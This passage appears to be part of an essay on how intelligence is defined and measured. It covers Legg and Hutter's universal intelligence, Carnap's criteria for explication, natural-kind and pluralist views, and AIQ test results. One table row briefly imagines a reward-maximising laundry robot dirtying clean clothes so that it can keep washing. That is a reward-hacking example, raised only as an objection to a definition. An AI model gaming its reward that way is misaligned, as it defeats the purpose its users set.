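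Legg and Hutter reinterpret some awkward definitions. When one refers to success within a culture, they point out that a culture is part of an agent's environment. They answer others with counterexamples. For example, V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person possesses, and Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. This counterexample works only if readers already feel sure that a library isn't intelligent.

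Sometimes readers won't be sure which definition is right. For example, Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do more, so the answer depends on whether a definition stresses learning or present ability. Legg and Hutter decide that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. This is sensible, but they could not have settled the question just by collecting more definitions.

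Legg and Hutter checked their finished formula for universal intelligence against their intuitions about simple agents, and were satisfied that it ranks a basic learner above both a random agent and Deep Blue. If it had ranked Deep Blue highest, they would presumably have concluded that the formula was wrong. They did not have to build or study the basic learner to make this check, so their judgment of the definition was largely independent of examined cases, but it still relied on intuitions about agents. People form those intuitions mostly by dealing with other people, so human beings may influence which definition seems right even if the definition never mentions them.

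Legg and Hutter concede that probably no single definition is objectively correct. They claim only that some are more concise, precise and general than others, which is close to Carnap's view.

### Explication

According to *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong. The useful question is whether the exact concept is a satisfactory replacement for the vague one, and he gave four criteria:

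- **Similarity.** The new concept can replace the old one in most of the cases where people have used it.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using it are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to state many general truths, which are theorems if the concept is a logical one and empirical laws if it is not.
- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

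"Fish" used to cover whales and seals. Zoologists narrowed the concept to exclude them, and Carnap considered the change an improvement because the new concept is more fruitful.

Someone who knows the language can assess a definition's similarity, exactness and simplicity without examining any agents. A survey can also help with similarity. In one survey of experts, Pei Wang's definition of intelligence received the most agreement of nine definitions, but only 56% agreed with it.

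Judging a definition's fruitfulness, however, can require studying agents. Carnap described psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact series of tests, then dropped it after finding no laws connecting it with anything else. Nobody could have predicted this from the definition's wording. Universal intelligence has been fruitful as a mathematical concept, since researchers have proved many theorems about AIXI. If we want to use it to learn about crows and robots, it also needs empirical laws, for example that agents with higher scores adapt faster to new tasks, and someone would have to study agents to find them.

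*On the universal definition of intelligence* applies the criteria to six definitions. Some of its conclusions follow, along with its preferred definition.

| Intelligence is… | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| what IQ tests measure | It is exact and has been fruitful in research on people. | It excludes infants and animals, and developers can train a machine for the test. |
| maximising reward | It is simple and has been fruitful in machine learning. | A laundry robot might dirty clean clothes so that it could go on washing. |
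| adapting to many environments | It covers agents other than humans. | It seems to include viruses that infect several species. |
| predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions | It explains planning and learning, and researchers can test predictions. | It needs a separate account of what counts as a benefit. |

The paper also uses similarity to argue against IQ. Average scores have risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, but many scholars doubt that people have become that much more intelligent. As Legg and Hutter did with the library, the paper compares what a definition implies with what people already believe about a case.

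It classes Legg and Hutter's definition with those about adaptation, and objects that tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and high pressure, would then count as intelligent. This is a fair objection to the word "adapting" but a weak one to the formula. Υ covers all computable environments, and a tardigrade, which copes with a few physical hardships, would do badly in nearly all of those that require learning a rule. The paper also objects that definitions by adaptation neglect planning, but Υ doesn't, because it adds up an agent's rewards over its whole life.

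Carnap found that people who argued over the definition of probability were using the word for both the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and how often something happens in the long run. He thought that no broader concept could cover both. Disputes over the definition of intelligence may be similar. Legg and Hutter measure how much an agent achieves, while Chollet measures how efficiently it learns, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Their definitions could then both be good explications of different concepts.

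### Intelligence as a natural kind

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a different account of words such as "gold" and "water". On their view, people use samples to fix what such a word refers to. The word then applies to anything with the same underlying nature as the samples, even if nobody knows yet what that nature is. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. He argued that XYZ isn't water, and that it wasn't water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two liquids apart.

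If "intelligent agent" is a natural kind term, like "gold", then humans, crows and dogs are the samples, and scientists have to find out what they share. Nobody could establish by proof or reflection whether a definition was right. A definition that everybody found intuitive could be false, and a machine that behaved intelligently in every test could still lack what the samples share, just as fool's gold looks like gold but is a different substance.

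The finished definition need not mention the samples, but, like "water is H₂O", it might still depend on a particular material. If what the samples share turned out to be something about nerve cells, no computer would be intelligent, however it behaved.

Scientists could avoid this result by looking for a shared organisation rather than a shared chemistry, but they can't learn from the samples which to look for. A crow is a sample of an intelligent agent, but also of a bird and of a living thing. Somebody has to decide which of these to treat it as, and whether to include less certain cases such as an octopus, an ant colony or a company. Scientists who studied only humans might settle on a feature of primate brains, which including companies would rule out.

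*On the universal definition of intelligence* says that defining intelligence is unlike defining gold or air, partly because intelligence is invisible and intangible. This is a weak reason, since magnetism is too, and physicists have still learned a great deal about its nature. A better reason is that the things we call intelligent may not share a single nature. "Jade", another of Putnam's examples, turned out to refer to two different minerals.

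The best-known evidence for a shared nature is g, the general factor of intelligence, but its scope is limited and some of the correlations are modest. *On the universal definition of intelligence* cites a combined analysis in which intelligence tests and tests of complex problem solving correlated at 0.43, so differences in one account for only about 18% of the differences in the other. Even a perfect correlation among people would show only which abilities vary together in one species. GPT-5's uneven scores suggest that a machine can be strong in one ability and weak in another, even when the two usually go together in people.

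### One thing or many?

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single thing to be defined. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two ends of a spectrum. Realists think that intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover, and that researchers can rank systems by how close they come to it. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, each inseparable from the body and surroundings in which it developed, and that ranking them on one scale makes no sense.

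Pluralists use the example of the desert ant, which keeps track of the distance and direction it has walked. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can return to its nest in a straight line of 50 metres. This works well on open sand but would work badly in a forest, where an animal needs landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and humans use different methods to solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that the problem exists only in the analyst's mind, and that the ant is just following chemical gradients.

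This answer fits badly with the example, because the ant is keeping track of distance and direction. If a biologist carries a desert ant from its food to another place, it walks in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food. We would expect this mistake if the ant is working out a way home, so the biologist has a good reason to describe it that way. But pluralists could accept this, because even if ants and humans solve the same problem of navigation, it doesn't follow that navigation, chess and conversation all draw on one capacity.

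Octopuses raise a similar dispute because much of their neural processing takes place in their arms, which can act partly on their own. Pluralists take this as a sign that intelligence belongs to a particular combination of body and environment, so nobody could extract a general method from it. Realists reply that a process can be physically spread out and still be a single computation. Who is right depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary.

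Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. They suggest that other properties may be more useful, such as an agent's efficiency or its danger to others. But a chimpanzee can learn to solve many more kinds of problem than a bacterium, and people will also want a word for that difference.

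Oldenburg and colleagues associate Legg and Hutter with realism, partly because their formula adds up scores from different environments. Adding up scores requires weights, but not a single underlying capacity. When economists calculate a country's output, they add haircuts to steel, using prices as weights, without assuming that the two have a common nature. Legg and Hutter likewise place no limits on how an agent works inside. Pluralism would therefore refute a definition that claimed to describe a natural kind, but it would do much less damage to an explication, because its proposer only has to defend the weights.

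More evidence about agents may not end the dispute, because the two sides interpret similar results differently. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft suggested that GPT-4 could be seen as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence because it did well in many fields. In 2021, Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating such successes as steps toward general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon.

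Some of these disagreements can be resolved. Realists may see a new ability when a larger model suddenly starts to pass a test, while pluralists suspect that the scoring produced the jump. Suppose an arithmetic test gives a mark only if all five digits of an answer are correct, and that errors in different digits are independent. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score rises from about 3% to 59%. An examiner can find out what happened by scoring each digit separately. But more scoring can't settle whether getting the digits right counts as the same ability that a person has.

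### Trying the measure on real algorithms

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test draws environments at random instead of covering them all. Each environment is a program, made by generating random bits until they form a complete one. A particular 3-bit program comes up once in 8 draws on average, and a particular 8-bit program once in 256. Simple environments therefore count for more, and nobody has to calculate a Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's score is its average reward over all the programs drawn.

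The reference machine runs a language called BF, which has only eight symbols, for steps such as moving along a tape, changing a cell and repeating a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. About 90% of programs stayed within that limit. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100.

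An extra bit reverses all of a program's rewards half the time. An environment that would give a random agent an average of 30 is just as likely to give it −30, so the random agent's expected score is exactly zero. This score follows from the design of the test, but Legg and Veness had to run the other agents to find their scores. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in this order.

| Place | Agent | How it chooses |
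|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and sampling possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0), but also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions |
| 4 | Q(0) | Learns how much reward to expect from each action after each observation |
| 5 | Freq | Compares the average reward of each action and ignores observations |
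| 6 | Random | Chooses at random, for a score of 0 |

Legg and Veness had expected this order. It stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when they gave it more computation for planning. Letting it learn from a longer stretch of its history seemed to stop helping at a depth of about 8.

The length of the runs mattered more. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its place in the ranking, apparently because its complicated model takes longer to learn. The original formula avoids a fixed run length by limiting the total reward in each environment, but Legg and Veness could not tell whether a random program would stay within that limit, so they had to choose a length. Their choice affected which agent came first.

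Legg and Veness say that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct". Their own experiment showed that an approximation of the measure behaves as expected and is feasible to build. The ranking could have come out differently, so it is some evidence that the measure orders agents sensibly, though "sensibly" here means in line with what the researchers already believed about the agents. They were also encouraged that BF was the first and only reference machine they had tried, since this makes it less likely that they had found an unusually favourable one, but they accept that this is a single data point.

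Later work supports the test only in part. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment and got similar results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents, but not for MC-AIXI. He also found that changing the number of available actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. He considers the test reliable overall but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the test to agents that learn with neural networks.

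José Hernández-Orallo had earlier tried to put people and machines on one scale with the C-test, in which the test-taker supplies the missing letter in a series. He calculated the complexity of each series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, since it skips two letters each time. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between one series that runs backward from a and another that runs forward in steps of two. Legg and Hutter report that people's results were "intuitively reasonable", but object that the test leaves out acting on an environment. Legg and Veness add that it leaves out exploration.

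Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also worked with Javier Insa-Cabrera to develop an interactive test, which they applied to Q-learning. The test's environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states, and the researchers used an ordinary file-compression program to estimate each one's complexity. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that Q-learning did worse as the environments became more complex, as the test's designers had hoped.

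Legg and Veness report that people who took a test of this kind did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They also raised an independent objection, that the environments no longer came from a universal machine. Both points are reasonable. But Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score very high compared to some algorithms, and most readers would still sooner doubt the test than conclude that a person is no more intelligent than a table of expected rewards. If people would reject any measure that gave humans a low score, then human beings are still the exemplar, even though the definition doesn't mention them.
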